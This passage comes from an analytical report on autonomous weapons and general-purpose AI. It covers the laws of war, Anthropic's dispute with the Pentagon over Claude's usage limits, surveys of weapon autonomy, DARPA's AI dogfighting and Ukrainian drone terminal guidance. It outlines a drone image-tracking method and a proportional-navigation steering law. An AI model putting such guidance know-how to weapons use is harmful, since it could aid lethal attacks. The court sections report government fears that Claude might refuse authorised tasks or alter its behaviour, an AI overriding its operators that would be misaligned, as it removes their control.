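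None of these proposals depends on whether a weapon contains a general-purpose model. The ban on targeting people would cover even a crude automatic gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line. But a ban on unpredictable weapons could well prohibit a system whose makers cannot predict how it will interpret a new scene.

The strongest reply to the legal argument is that generality may also help weapons comply with the laws of war. A simple seeker that follows a tank's heat signature cannot detect that the crew is climbing out with its hands up, but a model that can interpret images and context might recognise the surrender, or detect an ambulance parked beside the tank. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, in part because they need not act from fear or anger.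 If he is right, a blanket ban on general-purpose models could lead to more civilian deaths.

The reply is a good argument for giving a capable model the power to hold fire, but a much weaker one for giving it the power to attack. DoD could let a model call off strikes that a person has approved, but not let it choose targets. Such a model couldn't begin an unlawful attack, and recognising an ambulance is easier than deciding whether ten expected civilian deaths are excessive. However, the model could leave friendly troops exposed by refusing a lawful attack, and an enemy might exploit it by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks.

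### Who answers for an act that nobody foresaw

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked whom to blame when an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. He argued that the programmer may have warned of the risk and cannot control what the machine later learns, that the officer who deployed it did not choose the act, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths in it. General-purpose models make this problem worse, since their behavior often surprises even their developers.

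The argument is weaker than it first appears, because people can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the exact harm. A driver who sets off knowing his brakes are failing is responsible if he hits someone, even though he couldn't have known whom. A commander who knows that a model sometimes invents facts, and lets it choose targets anyway, can fairly be held responsible for taking that chance, and the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do. Responsibility is harder to assign when the model had passed reasonable tests and each person in a long chain of developers, contractors, testers and officers did a competent job. Criminal liability is especially hard to establish in such cases, because many war crimes require intent or at least awareness of what one is doing.

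Blame is much easier to assign if the developer has told the buyer in writing that the model isn't fit for a certain use. Anthropic gave DoD such a warning over the winter of 2025–26.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives a detailed account of what followed. Anthropic's terms for DoD were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions and couldn't see what DoD asked Claude to do.

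In autumn 2025, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, DoD told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that existing law wasn't written for the kind of surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also offered to help DoD switch to another supplier. His objection to lethal use was narrower than Cummings's, because it was about what Claude could do at the time and might not apply to a better model.

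Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to an account that DoD didn't dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, DoD would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Those threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

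DoD denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, in remarks carried by WFMD, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". DoD objected to Anthropic setting the limits. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told DoD at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. If this is accurate, officers in a crisis might have had to wait for the company's answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond these usage limits.

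A serious argument for DoD's side is that elected and appointed officials answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how a war is fought, and a software company doesn't. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A limit that looks clear in a contract can be much less clear in combat. For example, an officer might not know whether "lethal autonomous warfare" includes a drone that follows its assigned target after losing its radio link.

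### The designation and the courts

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for DoD and others that relied on them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. DoD then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Yet on March 4, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

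Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit | Declines to suspend the other designation |
| August 27 | District court in California | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
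| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the other designation by 2 votes to 1 |

Lin's August ruling concerned a 2010 law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that Anthropic didn't fit that definition and that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. Michael had warned in his risk memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. By August the government had largely abandoned that claim, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once DoD has installed it. Lin added that DoD was free to choose another supplier.

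The September ruling was decided under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas, in passages quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), wrote that DoD "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that DoD considered necessary and authorised. The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that what counts is "what Anthropic does, not why". According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's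 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two majority judges had already expressed concern about the technology at the hearing in May. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Opponents of lethal AI say much the same. If Claude is too unpredictable for DoD to rely on it to follow orders, it is also too unpredictable to choose whom to kill. DoD's case against Anthropic also supports caution about other suppliers, because the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other black-box model.

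Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The administration opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, DoD can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work.

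### The terms OpenAI and xAI accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that DoD had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of DoD's break with Anthropic. In *Our Agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company said it shared the objections to mass domestic surveillance and to AI directing autonomous weapons, and that its contract protected both principles. The contract nevertheless lets DoD use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, though it rules out using them to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or DoD policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software, limited the deployment to the cloud and arranged for cleared employees to stay involved. Axios reported the same month that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for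 classified systems.

OpenAI's limit on weapons is much weaker than Anthropic's in one respect, because it depends on DoD policy, which the department can change. If DoD stopped requiring human control over a certain weapon, the limit would no longer forbid OpenAI's model from directing it. OpenAI may have gained more in another respect, since a company that runs the software in its own cloud can enforce some limits technically, while Anthropic's were only contractual. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticising a competitor that had just won the work, and neither the full contract nor any record of how the safeguards perform is public.

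### Who sets the limit

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business by refusing, but its refusal set no rule for other companies. A company can decline to sell a model for a lethal use, but DoD can buy a similar model from a rival on looser terms. The company's limits might not bind DoD even while a contract lasts. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that US forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. No public evidence shows that they used it for either forbidden purpose, but Anthropic would have had no direct way of knowing.

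For now, the executive branch decides what a general-purpose model may do, within whatever limits Congress and the law of war impose. "All lawful uses" is less restrictive than it sounds, because US law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the main constraint on them is a DoD directive that the secretary can revise. Lin decided that the government couldn't punish a company for its views, and the D.C. Circuit held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither court decided whether Claude, or any other model, is fit to control a weapon.

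The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. In November Michael told CNBC that the company also barred its software from battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions in the California court record are far narrower, and Michael didn't explain the difference.

This arrangement gives the final decision to officials who are accountable for it, but the developer has much of the information they need. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from any wish to second-guess military operations. DoD can run its own tests, but it will learn about some failures sooner if suppliers voluntarily report them. Anthropic now argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply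 Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). A supplier that fears such punishment may still warn DoD privately, but it has less reason to state in a contract that its model isn't ready for lethal use.

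## Are more autonomous weapons a step toward general intelligence?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a general-purpose model, but most of the autonomous weapons that armed forces own do not contain one, and many are older than language models. If more general AI had made weapons more autonomous, machines would first have taken over functions that need some breadth of understanding, and the newest weapons would do more kinds of tasks than earlier ones. Two surveys of existing weapons and the records of two recent projects provide evidence on both predictions.

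### Two counts of autonomous functions

In the mid-2010s, diplomats who met at the United Nations to discuss autonomous weapons kept citing the same two or three examples. The ICRC asked for better data, and Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, compiled it from public sources. For five leading arms exporters (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France), she listed weapons in service from their largest manufacturers and recorded which functions each weapon could perform by itself. Her exact total is uncertain because published figures differ. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) gives 284 systems, while *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, January 2017) gives 256.

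For nearly every function, Roff entered x = 1 if the weapon had it and x = 0 if not. She then combined related functions into three indices, giving each function a weight w and scaling the result so that the highest possible score was 1:

index = Σ(w × x) / Σw

| Index | Main functions it combines |
|---|---|
| Self-mobility | Moving, persisting, navigating, homing |
| Self-direction | Identifying, telling apart, ranking and acquiring targets |
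| Self-determination | Deciding to engage, sharing information automatically, setting and changing goals, planning, learning |

According to Conn, most "smart" weapons scored highly on self-mobility and self-direction, but few if any had the abilities in the third group, self-determination. This group comes closest to JASON's idea of a machine with its own goals, although the index mixes different kinds of ability. A close-in gun gets credit for deciding to engage, even though it never sets itself a goal. A rising score would therefore show more independence, but not necessarily more breadth.

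*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), covers a sample of 381 systems from twelve large arms-producing countries. SIPRI tried to find three independent sources for each system and graded the reliability of what it found. The sample includes 195 unarmed systems, such as surveillance drones, but leaves out guided munitions, because mapping those would have required a separate study. It therefore excludes homing torpedoes and cruise missiles, which steered themselves long before most of the robots in the sample did.

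Movement was the most common autonomous function. Of the 336 systems that could move, 277 could direct their own motion to some extent. SIPRI found some autonomy in targeting in 154 systems:

| Role of the target-recognition software | Systems |
|---|---|
| Helps a person who decides whether to fire | 50 |
| Helps a person, but may also be able to engage alone | 31 |
| Can engage without a person's direct involvement | 49 |
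| Passes on information from systems that are almost all unarmed | 24 |

Most of the 49 protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles, generally with a person supervising.

Neither survey can show a trend by itself, because each describes weapons at a single point in time. Both also predate the mass use of small attack drones in Ukraine, so they are a poor guide to how many autonomous systems exist in 2026. The order in which autonomous functions appeared is better evidence of how autonomy grew.

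### What machines took over first

Homing was the first targeting technology to emerge, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here*, which draws on Roff's study. She defined it as a weapon's ability to direct itself to follow an identified target. Popular Science dates homing missiles to the 1960s, while Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) dates heat-seeking missiles to the 1950s. But navies were already firing torpedoes that steered toward the noise of a ship's propellers in 1943. They compared the sound reaching their different microphones and turned toward the louder side.

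Navigation developed alongside homing. By the early 1980s, American cruise missiles could correct their course by comparing the height of the ground below them with a stored map. In 2017, SIPRI found that most military systems with "autonomous navigation" still followed a series of coordinates an operator had typed in.

Target recognition dates from the 1970s and, according to SIPRI, had relied on the same principle ever since. The software checks whether what its sensors detect matches a signature stored in its library. It recognises a tank mainly by shape and height, a missile by its speed or radio emissions, and a submarine by its sound. Robot sentries were the only weapons that used such software to detect people, and they couldn't tell a soldier from a civilian. None of these systems could learn a new signature after deployment.

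A machine can do all this with almost no breadth of understanding if its surroundings are simple enough. SIPRI explains that the air and the sea contain few obstacles and follow well-understood physics, whereas a vehicle on land meets walls, ditches, pedestrians and other drivers. This helps explain why 221 of the 381 systems fly. The ground vehicles that could navigate alone mostly did so in areas mapped beforehand, such as the perimeter of a base. Engineers achieved autonomy by choosing simple surroundings and distinctive targets, which is also how they made close-in guns dependable.

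SIPRI was wrong in one of its forecasts, that armed forces were unlikely to field machine learning in weapons soon, because nobody could verify what a trained network would do. Trained networks have since spread through targeting software, including the Maven system and the guidance of some Ukrainian drones. Instead of a library of signatures, they use patterns learned from examples, so they are better at recognizing targets seen from odd angles or partly hidden. They can still find only the kinds of objects they were trained to find, such as vehicles.

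Weapons also now operate in a wider range of settings. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) contrasts older defensive weapons, often stationary and near their operators, with newer ones that cover larger areas for longer and may have more complex or changeable target profiles. The group campaigns against such weapons and reviewed only ten systems, so its report can't establish how common the change is. Roff saw a similar trend in her own data. In a *Foreign Policy* article that Conn quotes, she wrote that systems would have to take on "more things and vaguer tasks", and to learn and change plans while deployed. If she was right, weapons should by now be receiving vaguer orders.

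### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme gave software a difficult but well-defined task. It began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated contest in which eight teams built agents to fly an F-16 in close-range, one-on-one combat. In the finale on August 20, 2020, an agent from the company Heron Systems beat a human F-16 pilot in five straight dogfights, according to DARPA (2020).

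The rules of DARPA's simulated dogfight favoured the software. Defense Mirror's *AI Pilot Shoots Down Top F-16 Pilot in DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) describes a simple duel in which the aircraft used only their forward guns. The agent also received perfect information about both aircraft throughout the fight, which never happens in combat. Aviation Today (2020) reported that an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event pointed this out while calling the agent's aim "superhuman". A human pilot has to find the opponent, keep it in sight while turning hard and guess its speed.

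Lockheed Martin's entry came second, and its designers published how they trained it. Pope and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe an agent with two levels. The lower level consists of several policies, each a trained network that flies the aircraft in a particular style, such as manoeuvring into position or taking a shot. A single policy above them looks at the state of the fight and picks which one should fly. The designers trained the agent with a form of reinforcement learning that maximises the expected value of

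Σ γ^t × (r_t + αH_t)

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more. H_t measures how varied the agent's choices are, and α sets the weight given to that variety. The bonus for variety keeps the agent from settling too soon on one manoeuvre that happened to work. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) adds that the designers used expert knowledge to shape the rewards, and that the agent also beat an Air Force weapons instructor.

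This training teaches an agent to win a gunfight between two F-16s. The reward would not teach it to check whether the other aircraft was an airliner, and more practice in this simulator would not help it with a fuel budget.

DARPA then moved the software to the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the software taught itself by running "billions" of simulations rather than studying records of human pilots. It consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but engineers had to add a rule against overloading and breaking the aircraft before the flights began in late 2022.

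The agents completed 21 flights before the first dogfight, with two pilots aboard the X-62A who switched between agents to compare them. In 2023 the aircraft fought F-16s with human pilots, starting defensively and building up to attacks, and often came within 2,000 feet of its opponent. According to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024), these were the first such tests in the air. The Air Force had long prohibited machine learning in this kind of flying because of the risk, so the safety pilots had an independent way to disconnect the software. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, they never used it in the dogfights. This is evidence that the software flew within its limits, but not that it fought well. DARPA's programme manager declined to reveal who won because the results were classified.

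Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft in May 2024 while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). In April 2026 the school removed a larger advantage, the simulated target data that the software had received in earlier tests. A pod on the aircraft instead tracked a real T-38 jet by its heat, and the agent used that data to fly into position, making 27 intercepts in eight flights (Lockheed Martin, 2026, *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*). Lockheed Martin built the pod and the agent, and its announcement does not give the number of failed attempts. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded and were independent, the results would be consistent with a failure rate of about 11%.

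EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel test of an outside company's agent and of rules to keep agents within limits set by users, with a radar to follow. The Air Force is now extending the work to other aircraft. In July, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the service had recently begun testing more F-16s that AI agents can fly. The tests will inform its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In 2024, the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand of these jets within a decade, and Defense Daily's *X-62A VISTA Used AI For Practice Air-To-Air Intercepts* reported that it might reduce the number of competitors for the second batch in 2026.

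In six years, the agents went from having perfect information in a simulator to using a live heat sensor on a real jet. This is impressive progress in autonomy but very little progress in generality. People still choose the target and the type of manoeuvre, and engineers supplied the structural limits, sensor data and safety rules separately.

The case for generality is stronger for the training method than for the aircraft. Ilachinski (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, argued that the main lesson of AlphaGo was that much the same learning method might match or exceed people at anything easier than Go. Reinforcement learning has since spread to dogfights and many other problems, which supports his argument. But he noted that AlphaGo's success was confined to well-defined problems with plenty of training data. A method that applies to many tasks can still produce a separate specialized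 system for each one. The X-62A's training method also came from civilian research, so the aircraft is better evidence that AI research helps weapons development than the reverse.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The small attack drones that Ukraine uses in large numbers have a simpler job than a fighter jet. A pilot wearing video goggles flies the drone toward a vehicle or a position. Near the target, jamming may overwhelm the radio signal, or hills and trees may block it as the drone descends. The video then turns to static, and the drone usually misses.

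With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works, and the software stores that patch of the image. In each new frame, it searches nearby for the area that looks most like the stored patch, measures how far that area is from the point it is aiming at, and steers to correct the difference. The camera and the computer are both on the drone, so losing the radio no longer matters. For steering, engineers can use a rule that homing missiles have followed since the 1950s:

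a = N × V × ω

The drone's sideways acceleration is a = NVω, where V is the closing speed, ω is how fast the direction to the target is rotating, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction to the target stays the same while the distance shrinks, the drone will hit it, so the rule keeps turning the drone until ω is close to zero. The rule works equally well whatever kind of object the target is.

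The figures Shashank Joshi passed on to ChinaTalk, 15 to 20% for an average pilot and more than 80% with the software, have some support. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives 10 to 20% for drones under manual control and 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation. Both sources rely heavily on people who build or use the drones, so they may not be independent of each other.

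To hit its target, a drone must first get close enough to lock on and then complete the last stretch. The software improves only the second step. If it raises the hit rate from 17.5% to 80%, then at least 80% of drones must have been getting close enough to lock on all along, and without the software at least about 78% of those were missing. That is possible where jamming is concentrated around the targets. But the 80% may also leave out drones that crashed, or that the enemy shot down, before they could lock on. If so, the real gain is smaller.

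The operator still decides whether to launch, where to fly, what to attack and when to lock on, but can't call off the attack once the link to the drone fails. DoD's definitions, which don't bind Ukraine, would class such a drone as semi-autonomous because a person picked the target. A small change to the software could alter that classification. If a truck disappears behind a barn and the drone attacks a different truck that comes out, the software has selected a target, even if nobody meant it to. Some developers are working on drones that search for targets themselves, in which the software would select targets by design.

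Both armies also get around jamming by unwinding a thin fibre-optic cable behind the drone to carry the video. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but jammers can't affect it, and the pilot keeps control to the end of the flight. Units that want to hit a truck despite jamming are content with either a tracking program or a cable, and neither moves them toward a machine that understands the war around it.

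### What the drone budget can prove

DoD now wants such weapons in enormous numbers. Its fiscal 2027 request would give the Drone Dominance Program, which supplies one-way attack drones to combat units, $53.6 billion, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov:

| Purpose | Request, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against drones | 14.4 |
| Contested logistics | 13.5 |
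| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Collaborative autonomy, which presumably means getting machines to work together, accounts for about 8% of the total. More than half would go to logistics and defences against drones.

Hegseth also wants a separate, one-time sum of about $50 billion to move from thousands of autonomous systems to hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. He hopes to get it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. That became harder when Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, as Defense Daily reported, though Hegseth had said he would pursue the money this way whatever the result. Emil Michael has said that if Congress refuses, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for cheap drones.

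These are requests, so they show what DoD's leaders want rather than what the armed forces have. Michael's remark makes them more credible as a statement of priorities, since he named something the Pentagon might give up. But even actual spending would not show how general the software was, because a budget line for drones looks the same whether each drone contains a tracker of the kind described above or something much more versatile.

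When DoD launched Drone Dominance in December 2025, it set out to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. That price has to cover the frame, motors, battery, camera and radio as well as any computer. It leaves enough for a chip that can follow a truck in a video, but hardly enough for the hardware that runs a leading general-purpose model. Mass production at this price therefore favours narrow software, at least for tasks the drone must do without a communications link.

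Research budgets are slightly more informative because they sometimes separate kinds of work. SIPRI reports that of the $149 million DoD spent on its priority areas for autonomy research in 2015, $51 million went to machine perception, reasoning and intelligence, $73 million to cooperation between people and machines, and $9 million to testing. Even in this breakdown, "reasoning" could mean anything from planning a route to understanding an order.

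### General-purpose models and drones

JASON wrote in 2017 that weapons such as the X-47B and Sea Hunter were "not even a small step" toward autonomy in the AGI sense. The panel meant the ability to set independent goals, which no armed force asks for in a weapon. The range of tasks a weapon can perform is a harder test. A drone that could carry out any order a soldier might give would be a long way toward general intelligence, even if a person still gave every order.

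Engineers have been working on parts of such a machine since language models became good at writing code. In *ChatGPT for Robotics*, Vemprala, Bonatti and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a list of functions that a small drone could perform, such as taking off and flying to a point. A user then described a job in ordinary English. ChatGPT replied with questions when the request was unclear and wrote a program that called the functions in a sensible order, for example to inspect shelves in a zigzag. A person checked the program before the drone flew. Roff had this kind of vague task in mind, and no tracker or dogfighting agent could have interpreted it.

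A model can also control a robot directly. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained a model that understood images and text to output a robot's movements as well. It succeeded 62% of the time in situations missing from its robot training, against 32% for an earlier system, apparently because it could draw on what it had learned from the web. But the largest version ran in a data centre and produced only one to three commands a second. A drone flying at 25 metres a second would travel between 8 and 25 metres between commands, and jamming would cut its link to the model. Both problems are shrinking. In June 2025 Google DeepMind released a robot model that runs on the robot itself, without a network.

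These were civilian demonstrations with shelves and kitchen objects, but DoD wants something similar for combat. In January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, announced a prize challenge worth up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for groups of drones. The prize is evidence that DoD thinks companies could build this software soon, but not that units already have it.

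Fielded systems for coordinating drones don't need a language model. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, typically with one reconnaissance drone and two carrying bombs. People chose the target area and authorised the attack, and the drones worked out among themselves which should strike and when. Dividing a job among three aircraft is a scheduling problem of a kind engineers were solving long before ChatGPT.

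If DoD does field a language model that directs drones, the model may run far from the weapon. An officer could say "watch the bridge and tell me if trucks cross", and a model at headquarters could turn the sentence into a patrol route and a setting for the vehicle detector. Ordinary navigation and recognition software would then carry out the patrol and detect the trucks. The system would accept a much wider range of orders than any earlier one, although the drone itself would be no more intelligent. Its generality would also have come from a commercial laboratory's model. Nothing in the history of homing torpedoes, close-in guns or drone trackers suggests that armed forces would have achieved that generality by making each weapon a little more autonomous than the last.

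Autonomy in weapons has therefore risen mostly without generality. General-purpose models could change that, particularly in missions without a reliable link to a headquarters. If a navy sends an unmanned boat out alone for a month instead of a day because a model aboard can deal with fishing nets, distress calls and a broken pump without rules written for them, the boat's added autonomy will have come from generality.

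## Can general-purpose models do military work unsupervised?

The unmanned boat in that example would need a model that keeps working when nobody can correct it. Published trials are far shorter than a month at sea. The best evidence on how long general-purpose models can work alone comes from civilian software tasks, where that time has been rising quickly. The military evidence is much thinner, consisting mainly of planning experiments by the US Air Force and studies in which models play national leaders in a crisis.

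### How long a task models can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. "Length" refers to how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model runs. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on each task, runs each model about eight times on it, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve has the form

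p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are somewhat slower. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months.

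| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values date from January 2026. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

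The last row is a lower bound because METR is running out of long tasks. On its page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The original tasks took humans between one second and 16 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and the strongest models now fail too few. The uncertainty was already large in late 2025, when METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. In June 2026, METR described its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. Models have clearly become able to do much longer tasks since 2025, but these data are not precise enough to establish how much longer.

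A 50% success rate is good enough for a programmer who can check the result and discard it if it is wrong. A commander who leaves a machine unsupervised needs a much higher rate, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported a horizon of about an hour at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%, which implies that β was close to 1. If a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% had a curve of the same shape, it could do four-hour tasks at 80% reliability, but only ten-minute tasks at 99%. The 99% figure is only illustrative, because it extrapolates far beyond what METR has measured.

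The gap between the two standards can be even wider. METR's first estimates of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew nearly fivefold while the 80% horizon less than doubled. The AI Security Institute's estimate suggests that the 80% horizon has also grown quickly, but a planner who reads only the 50% figure will overestimate what a model can do without supervision.

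METR's tasks also favour the kind of work that models do best. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR acknowledged that its original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. It compared other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, although the data for many of them were less robust. Time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were tens of times shorter than for software. Much of the staff work in a headquarters is done this way, with an officer copying information between programs that don't connect.

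A computer can score most of METR's software tasks by checking whether the finished program passes its tests. In August 2025, METR examined how much this automatic scoring matters by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real changes to large open-source projects. The model passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing solutions that METR reviewed was usable without further work. Current models would do much better. But a plan for crossing a river has no automatic test, and the staff may not find out that it was bad until the brigade is already crossing.

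### How small errors add up

The boat's month would consist of hundreds of short jobs separated by long periods of watching, so it wouldn't count as a single 720-hour task. Whether the boat gets through the month depends on how errors accumulate. If a mission has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability s, then all of them succeed with probability s^n. For 100 steps at 99% each,

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

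A model that makes a mistake on one step in a hundred would complete a 100-step mission without error only 37% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it could fail on only about one step in 10,000.

This calculation is too pessimistic for a lot of real work, because a system can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose each attempt at a step fails with probability q, and a check catches a fraction c of the failures. The system repeats a step whenever the check catches a failure, and carries on otherwise. The chance that a step ends in an unnoticed failure is then

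q(1 − c) / (1 − qc)

If q is 1% and a check catches 90% of failures, about one step in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed, and the 100-step mission succeeds about 90% of the time. If the check catches 99% of failures, the same model completes the mission about 99% of the time. A mediocre model with a good check can therefore outperform a better model without one.

Checking and retrying work well for software because running the program exposes many errors and a failed attempt does little harm. Military tasks often lack one or both of these advantages. An agent can redraft a supply schedule, but it can't recall a missile or undo a radio transmission that gave away a position. Retrying also helps less when the same cause makes each attempt fail. If an agent gets an enemy unit's location wrong because it relied on a false report, which the enemy may have planted, it will probably make the same mistake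 again. A second copy of the model that checks the answer may rely on the report too.

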